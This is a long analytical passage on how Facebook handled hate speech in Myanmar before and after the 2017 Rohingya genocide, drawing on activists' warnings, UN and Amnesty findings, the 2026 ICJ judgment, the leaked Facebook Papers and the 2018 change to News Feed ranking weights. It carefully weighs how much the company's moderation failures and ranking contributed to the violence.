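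Cost alone doesn't explain why Facebook didn't hire more reviewers. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur, where Accenture later moved the work, earned $850 to $1,000 a month. At the higher rate, a hundred reviewers would have cost $1.2 million a year in wages, and Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. A manager who compared the cost of reviewers for each country with the advertising revenue from that country might still have hesitated. The activists accept that hiring reviewers was expensive, but they say Facebook also failed to make fixes that cost almost nothing, such as changing a word on the reporting screen.

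### The first warnings, 2012 to 2014

In June 2012, fighting between Buddhists and Rohingya in Rakhine killed at least 80 people, and violence that year displaced about 140,000, mostly Muslims. Hateful posts spread on Facebook, where one nationalist page had a name that called for beheading Muslims. That November, Htaike Htaike Aung, of the local group MIDO, raised the problem with Facebook policy staff at a conference in Baku. She raised it again in Bali in October 2013 and then emailed to ask how to get dangerous posts reviewed. The activists say the company never answered.

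In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker on a fellowship at Stanford, met Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice-president for communications and public policy, at the company's headquarters in California. He put her in touch with Internet.org, Facebook's project for bringing poorer countries online, and with two other officials, one of whom worked with civil society groups. Callan told Reuters that none of them "could deal with the actual problem". David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon called Phandeeyar, later said that Schrage wasn't much interested because the company saw Myanmar as a "tremendous market opportunity". Madden apparently did not attend the meeting, but Schrage's choice of contacts fits Madden's account.

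In March 2014 Schissler briefed six Facebook employees by phone on the doctored photos and dehumanising language he was seeing. Callan and Htaike Htaike Aung visited headquarters the same month and met the "compassion team", which mostly worked on bullying. In response, the team spent months with the activists translating the reporting tool and set up a private Facebook group where the activists could alert staff. But only one person at the company could read the reports sent through the tool.

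In July 2014 a false story that Muslims had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook in Mandalay, the second-largest city. Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, shared it. Riots followed, and a Buddhist man and a Muslim man died. Activists had posted warnings in the private group in the days before but got no reply. On the third day of rioting the government blocked Facebook, and when Schissler contacted the company about the block, it replied at once.

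Activists understandably took this to mean that Facebook cared more about its traffic than about deaths. A less cynical explanation may be that the company had built its monitoring tools around usage. An engineer could see on a chart that a country had dropped offline, but somebody had to read Burmese to see that a city was in danger. That explanation still traces the problem to the company's focus on usage.

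Wynn-Williams describes the same days from the inside in her memoir, *Careless People*. According to The Irish Times' *False Facebook reports about alleged rape sparked fatal Myanmar riots* (2025), she received an email saying that the authorities wanted the posts removed because people were dying. The case officer in Dublin doubted that the posts broke the rules but couldn't read them, and Google Translate didn't cover Burmese. Five hours later a manager reached the Burmese contractor, who was at a restaurant. It took another two hours to find out that he didn't have his work laptop. Wynn-Williams eventually got staff in California to take the posts down, and the government lifted the block four minutes later.

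Some of this is independently confirmed. Reuters saw messages in which employees told activists in the private group that there was a single reviewer in Dublin. Chris Tun, a consultant whom the government had asked to contact Facebook, also said he couldn't get through at first. He later arranged meetings at which the company promised to act on emailed reports of false news. The government soon found it had to translate the posts into English before Facebook could judge them.

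### Stickers against hate

After the riots Facebook also supported a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", which encouraged people to answer hatred with calm. The company produced free cartoon stickers that users could post under hateful messages, with captions such as "Think before you share". The activists who promoted the stickers came to believe that using them made matters worse.

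If they were right, the feed treated a sticker under a post like any other comment and could not detect that it was a protest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post calling Muslims invaders has a 5% chance of getting a like from the next viewer, a 2% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a reshare. If a like has a weight of 1 and the other two have a weight of 5, the post scores 0.20. Forty people then reply with stickers, and the software raises its estimate of the chance of a comment to 6%, which doubles the score to 0.40. The post moves up in more people's feeds, so more people see it, and some of them add stickers too, which raises the score again.

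Schissler told the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, whom Amnesty quotes, that the algorithms treated the stickers as "one more way people were enjoying a post". Madden told Amnesty much the same. An internal Facebook memo from December 2019 supports the general mechanism. It says that a comment expressing hatred of a post could count as a positive signal and spread the post further.

This is some of the only evidence from before 2017 about how ranking treated hateful posts in Myanmar, but it is limited. The activists could see which posts were popular but not their ranking scores, and nobody has published a comparison of similar posts with and without stickers. Posts that reached more people would have attracted more stickers even if the stickers did nothing to increase their reach. The mechanism is plausible and fits what the company later wrote about its system, but the size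 of the effect is unknown.

Facebook could easily have prevented this. It had issued the stickers itself and could identify every one, so its engineers could have given them a weight of zero or counted them against the post. The people who made the stickers and the people who ran the feed probably didn't consult each other.

### From Rwanda to Free Basics, 2015 to mid-2017

The warnings then became more explicit. In March 2015 Schissler gave a talk at headquarters to more than a dozen employees about anti-Muslim violence and Facebook's part in it. Over lunch one of them asked whether the platform could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said that it could. Two months later Madden also spoke there. He showed a doctored picture of the politician Aung San Suu Kyi in a Muslim headscarf, meant to discredit her with Buddhist voters. He said Facebook risked becoming in Myanmar what radio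 had been in Rwanda, where broadcasters helped organise the 1994 genocide.

Facebook responded mainly by trying to educate users. It launched its rules in Burmese in September 2015 and paid for educational material and videos about online behaviour. The Myanmar Internet Project calls this deflection, because the company kept describing the problem as naive users while activists were telling it about organised groups with a political aim. The best known was Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement that used Facebook to recruit, raise money and campaign for laws restricting interfaith marriage and religious conversion. Parliament passed those laws in 2015.

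The company's reluctance was partly principled. It wanted one set of rules for the world, and according to the activists it refused some requests because it feared that the same rule would restrict free expression elsewhere. Taking down political speech also deserves some care in a country just emerging from decades of censorship. But pages promising to kill Muslims already broke the company's rules, and it removed them when somebody managed to bring them to its attention.

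In April 2016, shortly before Free Basics, Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar. The programme let publishers earn advertising money from articles read inside the app, and articles with more readers earned more. Research by Victoire Rio, who worked at Phandeeyar, found that established news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015, but only two by 2017. Sensational sites had replaced them, and many published stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques or preparing for holy war. Rio thinks some of the owners simply wanted the money, which could reach several thousand dollars a month.

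In October 2016 Rohingya militants attacked border posts, and the army responded with a brutal crackdown. Facebook still depended on activists to find dangerous posts, and staff usually removed only the copy that activists had reported, leaving duplicates up. The company managed its Myanmar operations from Australia, so reports sent in the evening, when most came in, often had to wait until morning there. In November 2016 a local activist warned a visiting Facebook representative about mass violence, and in January 2017 Madden and Rio repeated the warning in a meeting with headquarters. In June a delegation came to Yangon and told Rio that the ordinary reporting button was the fastest route and that the average wait was six hours. Rio laughed, and when her group tested the button, it found that a typical review, if one happened at all, took closer to 48 hours.

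### Wynn-Williams and Meta

The outsiders' accounts describe what Facebook heard but explain little about why it didn't do more. Wynn-Williams worked in its policy department from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, and her memoir is the fullest published insider account of its decisions on Myanmar. She writes that she spent more than a year trying to get approval to hire a specialist on policy in Myanmar. She says she found a candidate in 2016 and that Joel Kaplan, then head of global public policy, turned down the hire in early 2017, a few months before the killings. She concludes that the country's people didn't matter to him. Human Rights Myanmar's *Facebook whistleblower alleges “careless” management failed Myanmar* argues that, if she is right, senior managers were negligent, perhaps grossly so, rather than just slow.

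Before the book was published, Meta circulated a document pairing its claims with earlier press reports, first shared with Semafor (*Meta braces for ex-Facebook employee's tell-all book*, 2025). In it, Meta said the facts about Myanmar had been public since 2018 and that it had already admitted being "too slow to act". The company also says the book is full of inaccuracies and breaks an agreement Wynn-Williams signed when she left. An arbitrator ruled against her on the agreement. In 2026 she asked a court to lift the arbitration order, saying Meta wants $50,000 for each violation (Fortune, 2026).

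Her book deserves some caution. It has no citations, she has a grievance against the company, and Pixel Envy, which is openly critical of Meta, points out that it is one person's testimony. A former colleague has complained that it gives other people too little credit. Still, Meta doesn't deny her version of events in Myanmar in its advance document, and the claims that others can check, such as the number of reviewers, hold up. Her account of the rejected hire rests on her word, and her account of Kaplan's reasons even more so, since managers also turn down posts for ordinary reasons such as budget. It is also doubtful that one specialist hired in early 2017 could have done much by August with so few reviewers.

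### August and September 2017

On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, the armed group behind the attacks of the previous October, struck security posts across northern Rakhine. Amnesty found that the group's fighters also massacred Hindu villagers. Myanmar's military called its response "clearance operations". Soldiers, with help from local vigilantes, killed and raped Rohingya civilians and burned hundreds of their villages.

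Facebook filled with rumours of further attacks. The military also posted there, through official pages and covert ones that investigators later traced. In early September two chain letters circulated on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One told Buddhists that Muslims were planning an attack for 11 September, and the other told Muslims the same about Buddhists. Rio emailed the company on 9 September to warn that the letters could set off violence across the country, and barely got an answer. Mobs attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in the towns of Magway and Taungdwingyi. In December she learned that her warning had reached Mark Zuckerberg.

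Harmful messages could also spread with little help from ranking. People forwarded the chain letters by hand in private chats, where no feed decided who would see them. Facebook's failure here was in listening and responding. In April 2018 Zuckerberg nevertheless told an interviewer that the company's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. Six Myanmar organisations wrote back, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and he apologised.

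The attacks in Rakhine continued through these weeks. One young man, Mohamed, told Amnesty that Myanmar's security forces killed both his grandfathers on the way to Bangladesh, and that he walked for 122 days to get there. More than 700,000 people, over 80% of the Rohingya who had been living in northern Rakhine, crossed the border in the months after 25 August.

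## 2017–2026: What investigators found about Facebook and the Rohingya

Refugees were still crossing into Bangladesh when investigators began to ask what part Facebook had played. Over the next nine years, UN bodies, journalists, a consultancy that Facebook hired, Amnesty International and finally the UN's highest court all published findings. Nobody now seriously disputes that Myanmar's army used Facebook against the Rohingya on a large scale. It is much less clear whether Facebook's software spread that material further, because hardly any investigators saw data that could settle the question.

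### A "determining role"

The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in March 2017, five months before the worst attacks. Myanmar refused to let its members in. The mission's staff instead interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and compared their accounts with satellite images, photographs and documents. They also identified more than 150 public Facebook accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya.

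In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, and that social media there meant Facebook. Critics have quoted the phrase ever since. The mission's written findings, published that August and September, are more guarded. They describe Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hate and the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence offline, which suggests it did not consider that question settled.

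Amnesty International's *Meta's new content policies risk fueling more mass violence and genocide* (2025) goes further than the mission did, citing the UN for the view that Facebook was instrumental in radicalising local people and inciting violence. The mission could show that hateful posts were common, that refugees remembered them and that the company reacted late, but not how many people had seen a given post or why it had appeared on their screens. When the mission asked for figures on hate speech in Myanmar, Facebook replied that it could not provide them by country. TIME magazine ran into the same problem and concluded that Facebook's effect on the army's campaign was impossible to quantify with the data available.

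### Soldiers posing as fans

In October 2018 Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* reported that the army had been running a secret operation on Facebook for years, with as many as 700 people working in shifts from bases near the capital, Naypyidaw. They created pages about pop singers, models and a beauty queen, attracted followers who did not know that soldiers ran them, then used the pages to spread lurid photographs and false stories, many about Muslims. Other accounts attacked anyone who criticised the army. According to Mozur, military intelligence also sent the two chain letters of September 2017.

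Mozur relied on five anonymous sources, but Facebook confirmed much of the story. Its head of cybersecurity policy said the company had found "clear and deliberate attempts to covertly spread propaganda" that it could link directly to the military. Facebook had already removed 52 pages and 18 accounts in August 2018, with almost 12 million followers between them (some people will have followed several). It also banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. It removed further networks in Myanmar on at least six later occasions up to 2021.

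*Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*, published by the law and security site Lawfare, argued that the report should complicate the debate about the company's responsibility, and it does. If soldiers spent years collecting followers under false names, then the army itself built part of the audience for hatred. Even reviewers who spoke Burmese would have seen nothing wrong with a fan page until its posts changed. But a page about a singer can gain followers because Facebook suggests it to people who like similar singers, and outsiders don't know how many of the army's followers came that way. The fake identities also broke Facebook's rules whatever the posts contained, and the company took the pages down a year after the killings.

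### The assessment Facebook paid for

Facebook commissioned its own inquiry from BSR, a non-profit consultancy in San Francisco that advises companies on human rights. BSR interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar in 2018, including activists and people hate speech might affect, and assessed the company's conduct against the UN Guiding Principles. Facebook published BSR's report that November, the day before the American midterm elections.

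BSR concluded that Facebook had become a useful platform for people who wanted to incite violence, and that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent this. Facebook agreed. *The Architecture of Hate* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) still treats that agreement as the company's central admission, but it concerns moderation, not ranking. BSR recommended stricter enforcement, better preservation of evidence, more openness about Myanmar and preparation for the 2020 election there. BSR did not measure how far the feed had spread any post.

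BSR also held that Facebook couldn't solve the problem alone, given Myanmar's laws and people's inexperience with the internet. That was fair, though the finding suited Facebook, its client. BSR seems to have been frank about what Facebook had failed to do, and its main limitation was the scope of the work. BSR was asking whether the company had met its responsibilities and what the company should do next, so it didn't need to work out what had caused the violence in 2017.

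### From failing to stop hatred to promoting it

Amnesty International (2022) made the more serious accusation, concluding that Facebook's systems had promoted hatred of the Rohingya as well as failing to remove it. Its researchers interviewed Rohingya refugees and activists, wrote to Meta, and read the documents Frances Haugen had leaked.

Amnesty's account of the causes is more careful than some of the headlines about it. It begins with decades of discrimination and describes the mass of posts on Facebook as fuel that helped create "an enabling environment for mass violence". Amnesty argues that Facebook made hatred more common and more acceptable, which made mass violence easier to carry out. The refugees' testimony supports the claim about hatred well, since they could describe the hatred they saw spreading. It gives weaker support to the claim about violence, because they could not know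 what their attackers had been reading.

Amnesty International (2025) has also pressed the older charge about staffing. In January 2025 it alleged that Meta had known since 2013, or had recklessly ignored, that its moderation in Myanmar was inadequate, and had misled American regulators and shareholders about it. This allegation rests on the warnings that activists gave the company every year from 2013 to 2017 rather than on data about ranking, and the warnings are much better documented.

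### Forty-three pages

The Human Rights Council created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) in 2018 to collect evidence that courts could use. In August 2020 its head complained that Facebook had not handed over the material he needed. The company supplied a first batch later that month, and by September 2022 the IIMM had millions of items from networks that Facebook had taken down. The IIMM was the first body investigating the violence to work with a large amount of Facebook's own data.

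In March 2024 the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar published an analysis of 43 Facebook pages with ties to the military. Some were official. Others looked like ordinary news or celebrity pages, and the analysts linked them to the military by checking who ran them, whether their operators used the same internet addresses as the army, and whether several pages posted identical material within minutes of each other. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 hateful posts, which portrayed the Rohingya as animals and as a threat to the survival of Buddhism. The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers.

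The pages published ten thousand posts in six months, or about 54 a day, which is one and a half per page. One Burmese speaker who knew which pages to look at could have read each day's posts in a morning. Finding the pages was harder, but some of them were the army's official ones, and activists had been complaining about them for years.

This is the best available evidence about who spread the hatred and when. The posts continued through the weeks of the killings, and pages with no visible connection to one another published the same words at nearly the same time, which can't have been a coincidence. But the analysts counted posts, not how many people read them. They also looked at a network that Facebook had already identified, starting eight weeks before the main attacks, so their count doesn't cover monks, politicians and ordinary users, or the years when people's opinions were forming.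 The IIMM's task is to gather evidence against the perpetrators of crimes, and it had no particular reason to test Facebook's ranking.

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) gave the analysis to the International Court of Justice as one of nine such reports, along with 40 detailed witness statements, according to *ICJ*, the IIMM's page on its work for the case.

### Genocide, and no ruling on Facebook

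In November 2019, The Gambia, a mostly Muslim country in West Africa, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention of 1948 at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* recounts how The Gambia used the IIMM's work to argue that the army had deliberately produced and spread hatred on Facebook. Myanmar answered that its forces had been fighting terrorists.

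On 19 November 2026 the court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya of northern Rakhine. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. It accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead and found that the attackers had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. Governments seldom write such an intent down, so in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) the International Court of Justice inferred it from conduct, which it could do only if nothing else reasonably explained that conduct. The judges set out the facts about hate speech in paragraphs 153 to 168, first the words of Min Aung Hlaing and the army, then the Facebook network. In paragraphs 402 to 404, they weighed hate speech as part of the background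 to the attacks, along with discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and the driving out of the Rohingya.

deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, quotes the finding that the state "portrayed the Rohingya both as subhuman and as a violent threat" and so helped make them a target for destruction. In another passage the judges held that the campaign and the discriminatory laws had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence", according to Solomon (2026), in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*. The rest of the evidence on intent was about what soldiers did. They burned Rohingya villages and left neighbouring ones alone, and they attacked women and children in ways that counter-terrorism could not explain.

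The Gambia also argued that the posts were themselves a crime, direct and public incitement to commit genocide. The court rejected this by fourteen votes to one. It accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but was not satisfied that they directly called for genocide or that the people who wrote them had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya.

The posts helped to prove the state's genocidal intent even though they didn't express such intent. To infer the state's intent, the court considered all the evidence together, and ten thousand dehumanising posts followed by selective massacres are stronger evidence than either alone. For incitement, it had to look at the posts themselves. Someone might call the Rohingya animals to frighten Buddhists, to excuse an operation that has already begun, or to get people killed, and the text of the post may not show which.

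The six dissenting judges had no doubt that the army had committed grave abuses, but they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain its actions. On that view, the Facebook campaign is weaker evidence of genocidal intent, since an army that only wanted to expel a people would also have reason to call them vermin. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026) reported that Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair.

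Facebook was not a party to the case and the court has no power over companies, so the court made no finding about Meta's conduct. Brett Solomon, co-founder of the digital rights group Access Now, nevertheless thinks the judgment "speaks volumes about Facebook's role in the violence". The judgment does show how useful Facebook was to the army. But a television station or newspaper chain could have been useful in the same way, and the court did not consider whether Facebook's ranking made it more useful than those.

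Campaigners often compare Facebook's role in Myanmar to that of the radio station RTLM in Rwanda, where an international tribunal convicted the men behind the station. Tech and Social Cohesion accepts that the comparison is limited. RTLM's founders wanted the violence, and nobody has found that Meta did.

### What the leaked documents can show about 2017

Of these investigators, only Amnesty has made a detailed case that Facebook amplified hatred of the Rohingya. Its evidence about the software comes largely from inside the company, and most of it dates from after the attacks. The table gives the dates of the documents that Amnesty and other critics cite most.

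| Date | What staff found or wrote | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Facebook's recommendations "grow the problem" of extremism; 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through its suggestions | Germany |
| 2018 or later | Automatic suggestions supplied over 70% of the views of one video by the monk Ashin Wirathu | Myanmar |
| Mid-2019 | Facebook acts against about 2% of hate speech | The platform in general |
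| August 2019 | Virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement are a significant part of why hate speech flourishes | The platform in general |
| December 2019 | A comment attacking a hateful post can spread the post further | The platform in general |
| March 2021 | Facebook removes 3–5% of hate speech | The platform in general |

Amnesty also cites internal studies from as early as 2012 as a sign that Facebook knew its algorithms could do harm. The studies provide little evidence about what people in Myanmar saw in their feeds.

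The two removal estimates, which have little to do with amplification, come from letters that Haugen's lawyers sent to American regulators. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes the letters at length. Meta used to boast that it found over 90% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, which can be true even if the low removal estimates are right. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, of which its software found 38, then the software found 95% of the removed posts, but 96% of the hateful posts are still up. The estimates suggest that Meta was removing very little hate speech in the years after 2017. Before that, with no Burmese classifiers and a handful of reviewers, the company can hardly have done better in Myanmar.

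The figure for Wirathu's video is the only one in the table that concerns both Myanmar and the recommendation software. It describes the period after the attacks, though people often quote it as if it described the period before them. Facebook banned Wirathu in January 2018, and the document describes a video of his that was circulating despite the ban. Most viewers saw it because Facebook offered it as the next video after they had watched something else.

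If 70 of a video's 100 views come from Facebook's suggestions, the video got more than three times the views it would have had without them. The real effect could be larger, since some of the other 30 viewers may have got the video from a friend to whom Facebook had suggested it, or smaller, since some of the 70 might have found it anyway. Either way, Facebook amplified a man it had judged too dangerous to have an account.

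The share of the Wirathu video's views that came from Facebook's suggestions doesn't show that the software favoured hatred. YouTube's product chief said in January 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time there, for videos of every kind. If Facebook's suggestions supplied a similar share of views for cookery videos in Myanmar, then they made all videos more widely seen, including hateful ones. That would still be damning, because Facebook shouldn't have promoted Wirathu as it did everyone else. Telling the difference would require the same figure for a sample of harmless Burmese videos, which Meta hasn't published.

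Documents from 2019 provide some evidence about Facebook in 2017. The company had been ranking posts by likes, comments and shares for years before the attacks, and the features blamed in the August 2019 memo already existed in 2017. The German research from 2016 found that Facebook's suggestions were leading people into extremist groups in a country with far better moderation than Myanmar's, and it would be surprising if the same tools had worked better in Burmese. But the later documents can't show how large the effect was in 2017, because Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018 and staff writing about the feed in 2019 were describing a system with new weights. That change came several months after the attacks, so it can't have caused them.

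Social media researcher Raymond Serrato analysed about 15,000 posts from a 55,000-member Facebook group of supporters of Ma Ba Tha, the Buddhist nationalist movement. *The Guardian* reported in April 2018 that activity in the group had jumped on 24 and 25 August 2017, when the militants attacked, and that interactions with its posts had risen by 200%. A feed that favours posts with more interactions should have shown them to more people just as the army's operation started. But Serrato could see only reactions, not views, so his data can't show whether this happened. The fear caused by the militants' attack is also enough to explain the jump.

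The 2014 stickers, which seem to have boosted the posts they were meant to rebut, are similar evidence, as is the rise of sensational websites between 2015 and 2017. Together, the evidence suggests that Facebook's ranking helped spread the hatred, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Facebook was not necessary for earlier persecution of the Rohingya. Myanmar's army drove about 200,000 of them to Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. The 1982 citizenship law left most Rohingya stateless. In 2012, when very few people in Rakhine were online, monks and local politicians organised against them with meetings and leaflets, which Human Rights Watch collected.

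Facebook probably wasn't necessary for the army's part in the 2017 violence. Soldiers acting under orders committed most of the killings. The army flew combat divisions into Rakhine in the weeks before 25 August, and the US State Department described the operations that followed as "well-planned and coordinated". No one has shown that the generals got the idea from Facebook, and they had hated the Rohingya since long before they had smartphones. Reuters did find posts from soldiers in those divisions, including one by an officer on his way to Rakhine whose friends urged him on with anti-Muslim slurs. The exchange shows that soldiers felt free to talk like this in public, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so from Facebook.

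Scholars who know Myanmar well have tended to resist the simple account for reasons like these. Christina Fink's 2018 article in the *Journal of International Affairs* treated Facebook as one channel for a hostility that nationalist monks and the military were already promoting. The most developed criticism of the simple account comes from Matt Schissler, who had briefed Facebook staff on the danger in 2014 and 2015, so sympathy for the company can't explain his view.

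Schissler (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, observes that people now widely treat the causal link between Facebook and the genocide as established. He thinks the research behind that assumption is too narrow, because almost all of it concerns posts about the Rohingya. The UN mission named five background conditions for the violence and included Facebook in its account of three: the long hate campaigns, the efforts to stir up conflict between neighbours, and the blaming of the wrong people for earlier attacks. In each case, Facebook's role was to carry lies or insults about the victims.

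Scholars of genocide have long known that its organisers must also get the undecided on their own side to join in, or at least keep quiet, and that they do this largely by threatening those who object. Schissler calls this in-group policing. He argues that Facebook suited it because the whole country could watch a threat against one person. His *Facebook and genocide*, a working paper for Yale University, looks at users who called other people traitors for showing sympathy with the Rohingya. The photograph of the aid worker whom users branded a traitor fits the pattern, because thousands of people could learn from the post what would happen if they spoke up.

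If Schissler is right, counting hate speech is a poor way to measure what Facebook did. People may want hate speech removed on moral grounds whether or not it causes violence, but the harm a post does depends on how it affects its readers. A post that never mentions the Rohingya may do more harm than one that insults them. The anthropologist Elliott Prasse-Freeman has described a similar kind of post, "hate bait", which contains no hate speech but attracts it in the comments. Moderators would leave such a post alone, and a ranking system that counts comments would presumably rank it higher.

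Schissler's criticism isn't much help to Meta, because he rejects the usual explanation as too narrow and offers one that could make the company's part larger. But he relies on reinterpreting public material and on his own work in Myanmar, and he hasn't measured how many people fell silent because of what they saw on Facebook. People who live under an army with a long record of jailing its critics have other reasons to keep quiet.

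### What survives the objections

Facebook could still have made the 2017 expulsion worse, even though there had been earlier ones. Local civilians joined soldiers in the attacks, and the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to hold them back. Military orders don't explain why civilians took part, but their beliefs about their neighbours might, and many people in Myanmar got most of their news from Facebook.

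State propaganda is also not an entirely separate explanation, because the state chose Facebook to spread it. Although the army had newspapers and television, it put hundreds of people to work on fan pages, presumably because it thought readers would trust them more than official statements from generals. The day before the judgment, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) blamed platforms for failing to prevent organised hate. That criticism holds whether or not the feed favoured the army's posts, because the army's network ran for years without the company finding it.

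Nobody has published a study of Facebook's effect on the violence in Myanmar equivalent to the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott's study of radio in Rwanda. He compared villages that could receive the station RTLM with similar ones where hills blocked its signal, and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the genocide. That estimate is contested. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted perpetrators, found that pressure from people they knew had mattered more than the radio. A study of Myanmar could compare townships by when they got mobile coverage, but many of the killers were soldiers from other parts of the country, so coverage in Rakhine would not reflect much of what they had read. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *2023 Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention Background Paper* (2023) found too little research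 of any kind on how social media relates to the onset of mass atrocities, apart from a few cases.

The 43 pages are the obvious place to start. Meta preserved data from the networks it took down and could presumably work out how many views of the army's posts in the second half of 2017 came from existing followers, from reshares and from its own suggestions. If few views came from suggestions and ranking, the sceptics would have a much stronger case than they have now.

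## 2018–2020: Facebook changes its ranking formula

Facebook changed the formula behind its News Feed in January 2018, a few months after the attacks on the Rohingya. Outsiders know more about this decision than about any of Facebook's other ranking decisions. They know how staff picked the numbers in the formula and what happened when staff asked to change them.

### The Facebook Papers

Most of that knowledge comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had served on Facebook's Civic Integrity team and left the company in May 2021. She took more than 1,300 internal documents with her, by the count in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues). The Wall Street Journal published the first stories based on them that September. According to Just Security, Haugen also filed eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission accusing the company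 of misleading investors. In her opening testimony to the Senate that October, she said Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but had put profits first (Hendrix 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*).

Her lawyers gave Congress copies with most employees' names blacked out, and a group of news organisations obtained them (Fortune, 2021). The collection became known as the Facebook Papers. Gizmodo later published well over a hundred of the documents with the help of independent experts, and Harvard opened a searchable archive in October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource.

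The Facebook Papers are less official than their name suggests. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker explains that most are posts and comments from Workplace, the version of Facebook that staff used internally, where anyone could post about anything, including projects they knew little about. Because names and job titles have been removed, a reader often can't tell whether a criticism came from the person who ran the experiment or from someone avoiding their own work. Documents that record weights, test designs or results therefore deserve more trust than documents that record opinions.

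### A fall in commenting

People liked, commented and reshared less through 2017. They had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing Facebook tried had helped. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Journal story on these documents, staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist admitted in 2020 that the company never really worked out the cause, though the teams suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts from friends.

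Zuckerberg gave the public a different reason. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, so Facebook would show them more from friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site, but said that time would be more valuable. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, promised more posts that "spark conversations" and warned Pages that they might lose reach, especially if people rarely reacted to their posts.

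Both reasons may have been sincere. An employee in an internal training video spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Facebook also gave up little. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, but the new formula slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a staff note from November 2019 credited the formula with increasing revenue and time spent looking at the feed. The two findings on time are hard to reconcile, perhaps because the first covers the whole site, including videos, and the second only the News Feed.

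### One point for a like, thirty for a long comment

Facebook called its new measure Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI. Managers settled on it in November 2017 and wanted it ready by the end of the year, so staff had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about which kinds of feedback felt meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments to estimate how much more people would post after getting that feedback. A comment could therefore earn a high weight because it encouraged its recipient to keep posting, whether or not it was kind or true.

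People told the surveyors that they cared more about who responded to them than how. Many cared little about reshares of their posts, which they saw as a matter between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the company did not seem to have asked about the content of posts or comments. Myanmar had about 20 million users, so it is very unlikely to have been one of the five countries. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change, pointed out that people there used Facebook more for news than for friendships.

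In the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as a heart or an angry face, earned 5, as did a reshare with nothing added. A "significant" comment, meaning one with roughly five or more different words, earned 30, as did a message or reshare that met a similar test. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only by belonging to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

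An invented example shows the effect these numbers could have. The calm post is a photograph of a village school that parents have repaired, and the enraging post is a false story that officials will hand the school to a minority community. The table gives the responses Facebook's software expects from every 1,000 viewers of each post.

| Response | Calm post | Enraging post | Points before | Points from January 2018 |
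|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emojis | 10 (love) | 20 (angry) | 5 | 5 |
| Plain reshares | 5 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Long comments | 5 | 40 | 1 | 30 |

Facebook didn't publish its earlier weights, so the "before" column is partly a guess. The 5 for reactions comes from *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which reports that reactions already had that weight in 2017. The example also treats the MSI points as the ranking weights. In practice, the company used the points to judge the feed and designed the ranking software to raise them.

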